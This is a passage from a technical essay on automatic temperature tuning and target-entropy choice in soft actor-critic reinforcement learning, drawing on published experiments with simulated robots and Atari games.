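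$\alpha$ gives the reward lost per extra nat of entropy only for small changes. Raising the entropy from 0.5 nats to the maximum of 0.69 lowers the expected reward from 0.8 to 0.5, an average loss of about 1.55 per nat, because the loss per nat keeps rising as the policy approaches an even choice. If the target is above 0.69 nats, no policy can meet it and $\alpha$ rises without limit. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) describes a similar failure in problems where the number of available actions varies. The agent may circle among states with few actions, where it cannot meet the target.

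The constraint is on the average entropy over states because this lets the agent lose less reward than if every state had to meet the target. Suppose the agent faces two states equally often, with a reward gap of 1 in the first and 4 in the second, and the target is again 0.5 nats. If each state had to meet the target separately, the agent would take the worse action 20% of the time in both, losing an average of 0.50 units of reward per choice. When only the average has to meet the target, $\alpha$ settles at about 1.89. The agent then takes the worse action more often in the state where it loses less reward by doing so, 37% of the time in the first state and 11% in the second, and the average loss falls to 0.40. Haarnoja and colleagues give the same reason in general terms, saying that the policy should be free to explore where the best action is uncertain and should act more predictably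 where it is clear.

### Tuned and fixed temperatures in the 2018 experiments

In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja and colleagues compared automatic tuning with fixed temperatures chosen separately for each simulated benchmark, using five training runs per version. Automatic tuning used the same settings on every benchmark, including a learning rate of 0.0003. It worked well on all of them, and the researchers concluded that it effectively removes the need to tune the temperature.

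*Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares automatic tuning with a fixed temperature in more detail. On four standard benchmarks, the tuned version did about as well as or better than the fixed version, even though the researchers had run a grid search over reward scales for the fixed one. They then tested how sensitive the fixed version was to reward scale, and the tuned version to target entropy, on HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and a simulated Minitaur robot. With a fixed temperature, the agent learned well on the three benchmarks at reward scales between about 1 and 10, but on the Minitaur it needed a scale roughly 100 times larger. With automatic tuning, about the same range of target entropies worked for all four.

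The Minitaur result is the best evidence in the two papers that tuning handles reward scale. The benchmarks need similar ratios, so one fixed temperature would have done reasonably well on all of them. The Minitaur needs a very different ratio, and the tuned version learned it with the settings used for the benchmarks. To get a comparable baseline, the researchers had to try a range of fixed temperatures, which they say is equivalent to collecting about ten times as much experience. On a physical robot, that would take days instead of hours.

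They also recorded entropy and temperature on HalfCheetah, with a target entropy of $-13$ nats. Under automatic tuning, the temperature dropped quickly at the start, when Q-values were small and the entropy term dominated, and the policy's entropy soon matched the target. With a fixed temperature, entropy fell slowly as the Q-values grew.

Neither paper includes the most direct test, which would be to multiply one task's rewards by several constants with automatic tuning on. The sensitivity experiment varied the reward scale only for the fixed-temperature version, and varied the target entropy for the tuned version. The results show that one set of settings can work for tasks with different needs, but not that the learning curve is the same at every reward scale.

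Later work on legged robots also favours automatic tuning. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid robots with FastSAC, a version of soft actor-critic for thousands of parallel simulations, and found that automatic tuning consistently beat the fixed temperatures they tried. Sabatini and colleagues found that it improved both stability and final performance. Both findings are brief remarks in papers mainly about other design choices, so they are weaker evidence than the 2018 comparisons.

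### The starting value and the speed of adjustment

The starting temperature is in units of reward, so the right value depends on the reward scale. Suppose two training runs are identical except that the second has rewards 100 times larger, and the right temperatures are 0.1 for the first and 10 for the second. If both start with $\alpha = 1$, the first begins with a temperature ten times too high and an almost random policy, while the second begins with a temperature ten times too low and may commit to one way of acting before it has explored.

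With Adam and a learning rate of 0.0003, $\log\alpha$ changes by at most about 0.0003 per update. A tenfold change in $\alpha$ therefore takes at least 7,700 updates, and a hundredfold change takes 15,400. At one update per environment step, 7,700 steps is less than 1% of a million-step simulation but about 5% of the 160,000 steps in which the real Minitaur learned to walk. If an implementation learned $\alpha$ itself instead of its logarithm, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 100 would take 330,000 updates.

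The early phase can also have lasting effects, because its data stay in the replay memory. Massively parallel simulation makes this worse. Sabatini and colleagues run 8,192 simulations for 24 steps between rounds of updates, so each round adds nearly 200,000 experiences collected at the agent's current temperature.

A widely used implementation lets the standard deviation of each motor command reach about 7.4 before the command is squashed into the allowed range. Seo and colleagues found that this, combined with a high initial temperature, sometimes made training unstable through excessive exploration. They lowered the limit to 1 and the initial temperature to 0.001. If the rewards were rescaled, the same limit on the standard deviation would work equally well, but the initial temperature would have to change too.

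Scaling the initial temperature along with the rewards solves this part of the problem. The two runs then start with the same ratio of reward scale to temperature. If their policies have the same entropy, $\log\alpha$ changes by the same amount in both, except for small effects of the optimiser, so the temperatures stay a factor of 100 apart. A designer who doesn't know the reward scale in advance can normalise the rewards and then choose the initial temperature in normalised units.

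Even with a good starting value, $\alpha$ must change as the returns change. In the earlier walking example, the stakes of a risky command rose 15-fold as the robot learned. To keep the policy equally random, $\alpha$ must also rise 15-fold, which takes at least 9,000 updates. Tuning can easily keep pace if the robot improves gradually over 100,000 updates, but if the robot suddenly discovers how to stay upright, the policy will be less random than intended for a while. If a normaliser's divisor suddenly doubles, the policy will be more random than intended until $\alpha$ halves, which takes at least 2,300 updates. A higher learning rate shortens these delays, but it also makes $\alpha$ respond more to chance variation between batches.

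### When the constraint is slack

If the return-maximising policy is already random enough, the constraint is slack and the correct multiplier is zero. Suppose A and B in the two-action example are equally good. At any positive temperature, the policy chooses them equally often and has an entropy of 0.69 nats, above the target of 0.5. The algorithm lowers $\alpha$, but this doesn't change the policy, so $\alpha$ keeps falling. If $\alpha$ starts at 1, it is about 0.05 after 10,000 updates and $10^{-13}$ after 100,000.

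Something similar can happen in a task with sparse rewards. Until the agent finds a reward, all its actions look about equally good, and $\alpha$ falls. With a learned critic, $\alpha$ stops falling when it is about as small as the critic's random errors, because those errors then make the policy favour some actions, and its entropy can meet the target exactly even though these preferences are noise.

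A very low temperature also leaves the agent badly prepared for real differences in reward. Suppose after those 100,000 updates, A turns out to be better by 0.1. The right temperature is now 0.072, and $\alpha$ needs about 91,000 updates to reach it at the same learning rate. The policy is almost deterministic for most of that time.

One response is to override the tuning when progress stops. The algorithm in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) compares average reward between recent periods. If the average has not improved, the algorithm pauses updates to $\alpha$ and uses a constant temperature in the actor's loss until the average improves. A constant temperature brings back the dependence on reward scale, so the algorithm also rescales the terms of the actor's loss to make performance less sensitive to the temperature chosen.

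### A critic whose correct values depend on the temperature

Because the critic's targets include the temperature, each change in $\alpha$ changes the Q-values the critic should learn. For example, if a policy with six motor commands meets an entropy target of $-6$ nats and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted entropies of later steps sum to about $-594$ nats. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.1 then raises the correct Q-values by about 59 units, even if the policy and the rewards stay the same.

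Much of this shift may be the same for every action in a state and so have little effect on the policy. But the critic takes time to learn the shift, and until it does, its errors can differ between actions. The actor responds to those errors, which changes the policy's entropy and therefore $\alpha$. Separate critics for reward and entropy would keep changes in $\alpha$ from disturbing the reward estimates.

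Tuning does not help the critic with very large or very small rewards either, because the correct Q-values still scale in proportion to the rewards. Reward normalisation is therefore still useful alongside tuning.

### Criticisms of the 2018 derivation

Ben You (2023) argues in *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* that the published soft Q-function leaves out the term $-\alpha\bar H$. The Lagrangian adds $\alpha(-\log\pi - \bar H)$ at every step, but the recursion for $Q$ includes only $-\alpha\log\pi$. According to this criticism, a positive entropy target $\bar H$ makes the Q-values too high and the policy too sharp, and the tuning overcompensates with too much exploration. The usual negative target would lead to too little exploration.

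The term is indeed missing, but I don't think its absence has the claimed effect. Subtracting $\alpha\bar H$ at every step adds the same constant to every reward, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the task never ends or every episode has the same length. Haarnoja and colleagues carry the term through their derivation, outside the Q-function. The evidence for the criticism is a single-seed comparison on Pendulum, where episodes have a fixed length. The term would not affect an exact solution there, so any difference must come from the learning process or from chance.

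The term does matter when the agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts. With a target of $-6$ nats and a temperature of 0.2, a policy that meets the target receives an average entropy bonus of $-1.2$ per step, so the standard algorithm penalizes the agent for each further step it survives. Restoring the missing term makes the average penalty zero.

Ben You also points out that the published loss for $\alpha$ lacks an average over states, so as written it would apply to one state at a time. Only the notation is flawed, since implementations average over a batch from the replay memory.

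Kobayashi raises a different objection, that with automatic tuning the entropy mostly converges to $\bar H$ and stays there, so the supposed lower bound acts as an equality. This contradicts soft actor-critic's reputation for making the policy as random as it can be without sacrificing reward. To change this, Kobayashi trains an extra network that outputs a non-negative number $\Delta(s)$ for each state and raises the target to $\bar H + \Delta(s)$. In tests on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant in two simulators, the modified version mostly had higher entropy and was more robust to adversarial disturbances.

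The objection describes the algorithm's behaviour accurately, but that behaviour is correct for the constrained problem. Once the policy meets the entropy target, only return counts, so the policy should not give up reward for more entropy. The objection is better understood as an argument for a different objective, in which extra entropy has value of its own.

### A floor under the temperature

Some implementations set a minimum temperature. In *Fixed-point neural samplers on discrete spaces* (2026), the temperature is $10^{-8}$ plus the exponential of the learned variable. The constant prevents division by zero but is too small to affect behaviour in most tasks.

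Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, use a much higher floor, 0.018, so that $\alpha$ can decay without vanishing. They trained a simulated underwater vehicle with eight thrusters to follow a pipeline, using automatic tuning with a target entropy of $-1.8$ nats. In the example where A and B were equally good at first, a floor of 0.018 would reduce the recovery time from about 91,000 updates to 4,600.

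A floor on $\alpha$ is in units of reward, however, and while $\alpha$ is at the floor the algorithm is ordinary soft actor-critic with a fixed temperature. Chin and colleagues also apply a reward scale of 0.1 in the critic's targets, because they found soft actor-critic and two similar algorithms sensitive to the size of the rewards. If the scale multiplies only the reward, the floor is equivalent to 0.18 in the original units. Halving the spread of all eight thruster commands would then reduce the entropy bonus by 1.0 per step. The progress reward is 48 per metre on a route of about 10 metres, which averages 0.46 per step if the vehicle uses all 1,040 steps of an episode. Entropy would therefore still have a considerable influence at the floor.

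Researchers often say that automatic tuning removes the need to tune the reward scale, as in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023). This is true of the optimal policy while $\alpha$ is free to move. With a floor of 0.018 on $\alpha$, raising the reward scale from 0.1 to 1 would make the minimum effective temperature ten times lower, so the designer would have to raise the floor to 0.18 to keep that minimum unchanged.

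## How should the target entropy be chosen?

With automatic tuning, the designer doesn't need to know how large the rewards are, but still has to decide how random the policy should be. For continuous actions, the usual target is the 2018 default of minus the number of action dimensions. The simulated HalfCheetah robot has six motor commands, so its target is −6 nats. This is a reasonable starting point if every command runs from −1 to 1. If the range is much smaller, no policy can reach the target. A negative target is also useless for discrete actions.

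### What the default means

A target of −6 nats for six commands averages −1 nat per command. A uniform distribution has this entropy when its width is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, which is 18% of the range from −1 to 1. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the entropy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2) = \log\sigma + 1.419,$$

so −1 nat means a standard deviation of 0.089. If the policy's average command is 0.3, about 95% of its commands then fall between 0.12 and 0.48.

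| Entropy per command (nats) | Width, if uniform | Standard deviation, if normal |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.033 |
| −1 (default) | 0.37 | 0.089 |
| −0.48 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 0.69 (maximum) | 2.00 | – |

The target applies to the total entropy over all commands, so individual commands can have different entropies. Suppose a robot has five useful motors and a target of −5, and the designer adds a sixth motor that does nothing, which lowers the target to −6. The policy can move the useless motor uniformly at random, which contributes 0.69 nats, so the other five must now average −1.34. Their standard deviation falls from 0.089 to 0.063, although the task hasn't changed.

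The default target of −1 nat per command has no special theoretical justification. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a different target for HalfCheetah, −13 nats, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.028, less than a third of what the default implies.

### How the target depends on action units

Like the change from radians to degrees described earlier, multiplying every action by $k$ raises the entropy of the same behaviour. With $d$ dimensions, it becomes

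$$H(ka) = H(a) + d\log k.$$

If the six commands of HalfCheetah ran from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1, the same behaviour would have 13.8 nats more entropy, so the equivalent of the old target of −6 nats would be 7.8 nats. Keeping the target at −6 would require the policy to be ten times more precise relative to the range of each motor.

With a fixed temperature, the change of action units adds a constant, $\alpha d \log k$, to the entropy bonus at every step, which matters only if the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. Automatic tuning replaces the fixed temperature with a fixed target entropy, so it removes the dependence on the units of reward but introduces a dependence on the units of action.

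A target entropy is usually easier to choose than a temperature, because a designer knows the range of each motor command before training starts but may not know what returns a good policy will earn. Many implementations also rescale every command to run from −1 to 1, which gives different robots a common unit.

That unit still depends on the limits the designer chose. If the designer doubles the maximum torque of a motor and rescales the command, a standard deviation of 0.089 means twice as much torque as before. The same standard deviation also means something different for a command that sets a joint angle than for one that sets a force.

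### Targets for discrete actions

A policy that chooses from $n$ actions has an entropy between 0 and $\log n$. Every such policy meets a negative target, so tuning would drive the temperature towards zero. *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings* (Christodoulou, 2019) sets the target to $0.98\log n$ instead.

This target is close to the entropy of a uniform policy. The Atari game MsPacman has nine actions, so the target is 2.15 nats out of a possible 2.20. If a policy meets this target and gives eight of the actions equal probability, it can choose the ninth at most 21% of the time, compared with 11% under a uniform policy.

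Christodoulou tested the algorithm on 20 Atari games, with five runs of 100,000 steps each, without tuning its settings. It beat Rainbow, a tuned algorithm that combines several improvements to Q-learning, in 10 games but did worse than random play in seven. The results therefore reflect how little either algorithm learns in 100,000 steps more than the effect of the target entropy.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, tested the target directly. They trained agents on 23 Atari games and a moon-landing task for a million steps, with targets of 0.98, 0.5 and 0.01 times $\log n$. They also tried a schedule that lowers the target during training. These are some of their average scores over three runs:

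| Task | Target 0.98 | Target 0.5 | Target 0.01 | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | 253 | 1,213 | 1,316 | 1,408 |
| Krull | 1,647 | 3,384 | 4,717 | 4,718 |
| Seaquest | 38 | 170 | 70 | 117 |
| Hero | 290 | 481 | 201 | 1,909 |
| Crazy Climber | 3,561 | 2,036 | 113 | 4 |
| Lunar Lander | −218 | 187 | −252 | 277 |

Among the three fixed targets, 0.5 had the best score in 13 of the 24 tasks, 0.01 in six and 0.98 in five. Some of the wins for 0.98 don't show learning. In Pong its score was about the same as random play, and in Crazy Climber it was about half the random score that Christodoulou reports. An almost random policy came first there because the other policies had settled on worse behaviour.

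A very low target can also fail because the policy's entropy never falls that far. In MsPacman, the target was $0.01\log 9$, or 0.022 nats, but the entropy levelled off at about 0.1. Because it stayed above the target, the temperature fell exponentially. Xu and colleagues explain that some actions in the game have almost the same effect, so the policy has little reason to prefer one of them. In BattleZone, where the policy could become almost deterministic, a target at the same fraction of maximum entropy did not make the temperature collapse.

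Committing to an action early is also harder to undo when actions are discrete. An actor that outputs a normal distribution can change the mean without changing the spread. With discrete actions, the same outputs determine both which action is most likely and how likely it is. Once one action has nearly all the probability, the actor's gradients become very small, so the policy changes slowly.

The schedule starts the target at the maximum entropy, $\log n$, and multiplies it by 0.9 whenever the policy's average entropy has settled near it. About seven cuts bring the target to half the maximum. Xu and colleagues say that the schedule was best in eight tasks, more than any fixed target, but in their table the fixed target of 0.5 is also best in eight. Some of the schedule's largest wins are uncertain. In Hero, for example, its average score of 1,909 has a standard deviation of 1,353.

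The schedule worked badly with soft Q-learning, which computes its policy directly from $Q/\alpha$. When the target entropy drops, so does the temperature, and the policy changes immediately. In Seaquest, the agent's score fell to zero after one such drop. Soft actor-critic has a separate actor network that takes time to adjust, so the critic's training target is steadier.

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, argue that two other problems matter more than the target. They say that sudden changes in the policy's entropy disturb the critic, and that taking the lower of two critics' estimates makes values too low and discourages exploration. Their version penalises the actor when its entropy moves away from what it was when the agent collected the data, averages the two critics' estimates, and limits how far those estimates can move at each update.

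They trained this version on 20 Atari games for 10 million steps, with three runs per game. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%, its mean score was 220%, compared with 151% for ordinary discrete soft actor-critic and 187% for Rainbow. The medians were 114%, 91% and 79%, in the same order. The paper also shows a much wider gap at one million steps, but its scores there for discrete soft actor-critic are the ones Christodoulou reported after 100,000 steps.

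The two explanations are compatible. Xu and colleagues show that the target can greatly change results within a million steps, while Zhou and colleagues show that changes to the actor and critic losses can also bring large gains. Neither paper varies both, so it is unclear how much the target would matter with the improved losses.

### Why the temperature grows when no policy can reach the target

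A command that runs from $-b$ to $b$ has a maximum entropy of $\log(2b)$. The default of −1 nat is therefore out of reach if $b$ is below 0.18. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* gives the example of a command between −0.005 and 0.005, whose maximum is −4.6 nats. (The paper prints −2, which is the base-10 logarithm.)

When the target is out of reach, even an almost uniform policy has too little entropy, so tuning keeps raising the temperature.

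For example, six commands that each range from −0.1 to 0.1 have a maximum total entropy of −9.7 nats, well below the default target of −6. At the learning rate in the earlier examples, the temperature can grow by a factor of about $10^{13}$ over 100,000 updates. The reward soon becomes negligible compared with the entropy term, and the critic must fit ever larger values. An upper limit on the temperature would stop this growth, but the policy would remain almost uniform.

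### A target that adapts to the available actions

*Decoupling regularization from the action space* proposes placing the target between two reference policies:

$$\bar H(s) = x\,H(U_s) + (1-x)\,H(V_s).$$

Here $U_s$ is the uniform policy over the actions available in state $s$, $V_s$ is the least random policy the designer considers reasonable, and $x$ is a number between 0 and 1. For discrete actions, $V_s$ can be deterministic, so the target is $x\log n$, where $n$ is the number of actions available in $s$. With $x = 0.77$, the target is 0.53 nats in a state with two actions and 2.31 nats in a state with 20. A single target of 1 nat would be impossible with two actions and quite strict with 20.

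For continuous actions, a deterministic policy has an entropy of minus infinity, so it can't serve as the lower reference. The paper instead uses a uniform distribution of width 0.001, whose entropy is −6.9 nats. It recommends $x = 0.77$ because this gives a target of about −1.06 for each command that ranges from −1 to 1, which is close to the default.

The rule keeps the target achievable, but it doesn't fully remove the dependence on action units. If a command's range shrinks to between −0.1 and 0.1, the target becomes −2.83 nats. A uniform distribution with that entropy covers 30% of the new range, whereas the original target covers only 17% of the original range. They differ because the width of the lower reference stays at 0.001. Defining that width as a fixed fraction of the range would remove the difference.

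The paper also proposes a version for fixed temperatures, which divides the temperature by the difference in entropy between the two reference policies. For discrete actions, the temperature becomes $\alpha/\log n$. This weakens the agent's preference for states with many options, which made it favour action B in the earlier two-step example. In a similar example, one first action leads straight to the end and another leads to a state with $n$ equally good options. The ordinary agent takes the direct route with probability $1/(n+1)$, but with the adjusted temperature the probability is 1/3 for every $n$.

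The first experiment used a grid with a variable number of dimensions. Each action moves the agent one step up or down along one dimension, and every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the opposite corner. At a temperature of 0.4, ordinary soft Q-learning took extremely long to get there when the grid had more than six dimensions, because the entropy bonus then exceeds the penalty for a step. With $m$ dimensions there are $2m$ actions, so choosing at random earns a bonus of $0.4\log(2m)$ per step, which is 0.99 for six dimensions and 1.06 for seven. From seven dimensions on, the agent therefore does better by wandering forever. With the adjusted temperature, the bonus is at most 0.4, and the agent's route stayed fairly close to the shortest one.

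The second set of experiments used simulated robots from the DeepMind Control benchmark, with several ranges for the motor commands. Only the smallest range, −0.1 to 0.1, was too narrow for the default target to be reachable. At that range, automatic tuning with the default target drove the temperature very high and learning failed. The adaptive target avoided this failure. At a larger range, the two targets performed about equally well.

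With a fixed temperature of 0.25, the adjusted version matched or outperformed the ordinary one. However, by the paper's formula, the adjustment lowers the temperature for a robot with six commands from 0.25 to about 0.005, so some of the improvement may come from the lower temperature.

In the third experiment, the agent built drug-like molecules from fragments, and the number of possible additions varied from state to state. Soft Q-learning with the adjusted temperature had a higher median reward and found more distinct, high-reward molecules than the ordinary version. It also did better than a generative flow network, a method designed to sample molecules in proportion to their reward. This experiment is the best test of adjusting for state-dependent actions, but it used a fixed temperature, so it did not test the adaptive target. The paper presents all three experiments' results mainly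 as curves, so the effect sizes are hard to compare.

### Trying different targets for continuous control

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (*Soft Decomposed Policy-Critic*, 2023) divide the range of each motor command into discrete values, usually 20, and learn a separate distribution over each command's values. The policy's entropy then depends on the number of values. In their example, the same bell-shaped policy has an entropy of 2.18 nats with 20 values and 3.78 nats with 100. They correct for this by converting the probabilities to densities, which brings the two figures within 0.01 nats. An entropy target then means about the same thing at every resolution, and a target of −1 corresponds to the continuous default.

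With this correction, Zhang and colleagues tried targets from −2 to 1 nat per command on three simulated robots. Targets from −2 to 0 all gave reasonable results, though Hopper did better with higher targets and Walker2d and Ant with lower ones. At a target of 1, training failed on all three robots. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to too much exploration. More specifically, no policy could reach this target, because the maximum entropy for a command between −1 and 1 is 0.69 nats. They capped the temperature at about 7.4, which would have kept it from growing indefinitely, but a temperature that high could still have made the policy nearly uniform.

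The best target also depended on the algorithm. In a second version of the method, which computes the policy from estimated action values, a target of 0 worked best on all four robots tested. A target that works well for one algorithm may therefore work poorly for another, even on the same task.

### Targets stated as a standard deviation

Kim and colleagues set the target entropy for FlashSAC by choosing a standard deviation, $\sigma = 0.15$, and converting it to nats with the entropy formula for a normal distribution. They used this value in all their experiments. It corresponds to −0.48 nats per command, so the policy is somewhat more random than with the default of −1. For a humanoid with 29 joints, the total is −13.9 nats instead of −29.

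Setting the target entropy through a standard deviation $\sigma$ is meant to avoid choosing a target for each robot. The default target also grows in proportion to the number of commands, however, so the real advantage of $\sigma$ is that it is easier to understand and convert. If the range of every command doubles, the designer must remember to double $\sigma$.

Kim and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25 on two robot-hand tasks and two humanoid walking tasks. The final scores were similar for all five, with the best results between 0.15 and 0.2. These values correspond to −1.58 to 0.03 nats per command, close to the range that worked for Zhang and colleagues.

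A target for the entropy per step can't control how long a random disturbance lasts, which also affects exploration. FlashSAC draws a random disturbance for the motors and often holds it for several steps, which sped up learning and improved the final scores. Independent disturbances tend to cancel out as the robot moves, while a sustained one can push it somewhere new. Each individual action has the same distribution in both cases, so the entropy per step is also the same.

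*Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (You, Liu et al., 2026) also uses a target standard deviation of 0.15. Its algorithm, which learns from camera images, borrows soft actor-critic's tuning rule but is not a version of soft actor-critic, because it relies on fresh data. When the algorithm includes entropy in the reward, it measures entropy relative to the target, so a policy at the target receives no bonus or penalty. The paper uses the entropy term in only 3 of its 11 environments, so its results provide little evidence about whether 0.15 suits most tasks.

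The conversion between entropy and standard deviation is exact only for a normal distribution. Many actors draw a command from a normal distribution and then squash it into the range from −1 to 1, which reduces the spread near the limits. A standard deviation of 0.1 before squashing shrinks to about 0.007 when the average command is 0.96, and the entropy falls by 2.6 nats. A policy that pushes some motors to their limits can therefore meet the target while using more noise elsewhere.

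### Bounded measures of randomness

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCQ*, replace entropy itself. The usual bonus for a sampled command $a_i$ is $-\log\pi(a_i|s)$, which is negative wherever the density exceeds 1. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, it is −1.38 at the centre. Wu and colleagues argue that these negative bonuses pull the policy's average action back and forth and make the critic unstable when data are scarce. They use a score that always lies between 0 and 1:

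$$h_i = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(\ell_i+0.3)/0.55\big)}, \qquad \ell_i = -\log\pi(a_i|s).$$

They set the target score to about 0.257 per command, the value for a standard deviation of 0.1.

The comparison used three simulated robot-hand tasks, with five runs per task, starting from a single successful demonstration. Averaged over training and the three tasks, the success rate was 0.485 with ordinary entropy and 0.581 with the bounded score. Replacing only the negative bonuses with zero gave 0.532. Most of the bounded score's gain came from the hammer and pen tasks, and the difference on the door task was only 0.016.

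Wu and colleagues conclude that keeping the bonus positive accounts for much of the improvement. Positivity can't be the whole explanation, because adding a constant to the bonus would also make it positive for most actions without changing the actor's gradient. Replacing negative bonuses with zero does change the gradient, since it removes the incentive to spread out wherever the density is above 1. It also changes the critic's targets. The new measures helped on these tasks, but the experiment doesn't show which of these changes was responsible.

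A bounded score also depends on action units. If every command's range becomes ten times wider, the score for the same behaviour rises from about 0.26 to 0.96. The curve is almost flat near 0.96, so further changes in randomness barely affect the score. Wu and colleagues avoid this by rescaling all commands to between −1 and 1.

### Is a target easier to transfer than a reward scale?

For continuous control with rescaled commands, similar target entropies mostly work across tasks. The most direct evidence is the Minitaur experiment in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where about the same range of target entropies worked for robots that needed very different reward scales. FlashSAC provides broader evidence by using one target for more than 60 tasks, although it tested alternative targets on only four.

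Part of this apparent robustness comes from how the two settings affect behaviour. In the earlier example with quadratic action values, the standard deviation of the commands was proportional to the square root of the temperature, so the fivefold range of standard deviations that Kim and colleagues tried corresponds to a 25-fold range of temperatures. A flat result over that range shows that these four tasks tolerate a wide range of randomness, not that the same amount is right for every task. A fixed temperature might also work over a similarly wide range on each of them. The advantage of the target is that the ranges that work for different tasks overlap more.

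A designer can start with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.15 before knowing anything about the rewards, and lower it if the task needs precise movements throughout. The designer should first check that the target entropy is reachable given the range of each command.

The evidence for discrete actions is much less encouraging. Judging by Xu and colleagues' results, half of the maximum entropy is a better starting point than 98%, but it was the best of the three fixed targets in only about half of their tasks. The maximum entropy depends only on the number of actions, not on how many of them are interchangeable, which is why the same fraction of the maximum made the temperature collapse in MsPacman but not in BattleZone.

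## Should the entropy bonus count in the value estimates?

The entropy bonus usually shouldn't count in the value estimates if the aim is a high return. In most published comparisons, soft actor-critic learns at least as well when entropy appears only in the actor's loss and the critic estimates ordinary return. Counting entropy in the critic can also distort the objective in tasks whose episodes can end. The best reason to count it there is that it steers the agent towards states where it can make mistakes and still do well.

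### Two roles for one temperature

The actor's loss includes an entropy term, weighted by the temperature, that makes the choice of action in the current state more random. The agent is already in that state, so this term can't make the state more or less worth reaching. The critic's target adds the temperature-weighted entropy of the next choice to the value of the current action, which rewards the agent for reaching states where it can act randomly. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call the first term the entropy cost and the second the entropy reward.

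The second term alone reversed the agent's preference in the earlier two-step example. Without it, action B is worth 0.5 at every temperature, and at $\alpha = 1$ the agent takes B 38% of the time instead of 71%.

Multiplying every reward by ten at a fixed temperature makes the policy favor higher-value actions more strongly and makes future entropy count a tenth as much relative to reward. To change one effect without the other, the algorithm needs separate temperatures for the actor and the critic. Setting the critic's temperature to zero gives the actor-only version, which leaves the entropy bonus out of the value estimates.

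### Episodes that can end

When an episode ends, the critic's target contains only the final reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* implements this with a terminal flag, which removes both the next state's value and its entropy bonus. An agent that ends an episode therefore gives up all later entropy bonuses, or avoids them if they are negative.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the agent chooses uniformly among four actions, with an entropy of 1.386 nats. Each further step then adds $1.386\alpha - 1$ to the soft return, an amount that is positive once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.72. At $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, wandering forever has a soft return of about 39, although the designer meant the penalty to make the agent finish quickly. If the rewards are ten times larger, the penalty is 10 per step and the agent does better by ending the episode.

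With continuous actions the sign can flip. The table adds a robot with six motor commands that earns 1 per step for staying upright.

| Situation | Reward per step | Entropy (nats) | Temperature | Soft reward per further step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely actions | −1 | 1.386 | 0.5 | −0.31 |
| Same, higher temperature | −1 | 1.386 | 1 | +0.39 |
| Same, rewards multiplied by 10 | −10 | 1.386 | 1 | −8.61 |
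| Robot, uniform commands | +1 | 4.16 | 0.2 | +1.83 |
| Robot, at the default target of −6 | +1 | −6 | 0.2 | −0.20 |

Early in training, the entropy bonus nearly doubles the robot's incentive to stay upright, adding 0.83 to a reward of 1. Once the policy meets its entropy target, the bonus is negative and outweighs the reward for staying upright, so the robot would gain by falling. Larger rewards don't help if the algorithm tunes the temperature, because $\alpha$ and the penalty grow in proportion to the reward.

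An alternative to the entropy bonus is a penalty on the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform policy. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) use this form in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*. With $n$ actions the penalty is $\alpha(\log n - H)$, so it differs from the entropy bonus only by a constant, but they found that the constant mattered in Atari games because a positive bonus at each step encourages longer episodes. The penalty is never negative, so a further step can never be worth more than its reward. This removes the first distortion but worsens the second. For the robot at −6 nats, the divergence from uniform commands is 10.2 nats, which makes the penalty 2.0 per step instead of 1.2.

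### The 2022 ablations

Yu and colleagues compared ordinary soft actor-critic with two variants. SACLite removes entropy from the critic and keeps it in the actor. SACZero keeps it in both but subtracts a running average from the critic's bonus, so that a step with average entropy gets no bonus, whether that average is positive or negative.

Their simplest task is a chain of five nodes. The agent starts at the left end, receives a reward of −0.05 per step, and finishes when it reaches the right end. Each action is a number between −1 and 1, and the agent moves right only if that number is at least 0.8. At a fixed temperature of 0.2, a uniform policy receives an entropy bonus of 0.14 per step, so each extra step yields a net gain of 0.09. Ordinary soft actor-critic made almost no progress over nine seeds, while both variants learned the task. With the same policy and temperature, multiplying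 the rewards by more than about 2.8 would have made each extra step a net loss.

With automatic tuning, ordinary soft actor-critic eventually solved the problem, but it learned more slowly than the variants. When the chain was changed so that reaching the right end no longer ended the episode, all three versions performed about equally well. This is good evidence that termination caused the earlier failure.

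The same thing happened with a simulated two-legged walker when the temperature started at 1. The robot could earn 300 by walking to a distant goal and lost 100 if it fell. Under ordinary soft actor-critic, it learned to do the splits and stay there until the 1,600-step limit, collecting entropy bonuses. The bonuses had largely decayed after about 1.2 million steps, but the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million. Behavior learned at a high temperature can therefore persist after the temperature falls.

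The main study covers 26 tasks, all with automatic tuning:

| Tasks | Ordinary version compared with SACLite |
|---|---|
| Robot-arm manipulation (4) | Much worse on two |
| Box2D, including the walker (4) | Worse on both walker tasks; a lower starting temperature helped on one |
| MuJoCo locomotion (4) | About the same |
| DeepMind Control (8) | Much worse on three, about the same on five |
| Navigation with a safety constraint (6) | Slower on the goal and button tasks; struggled on the pushing tasks |

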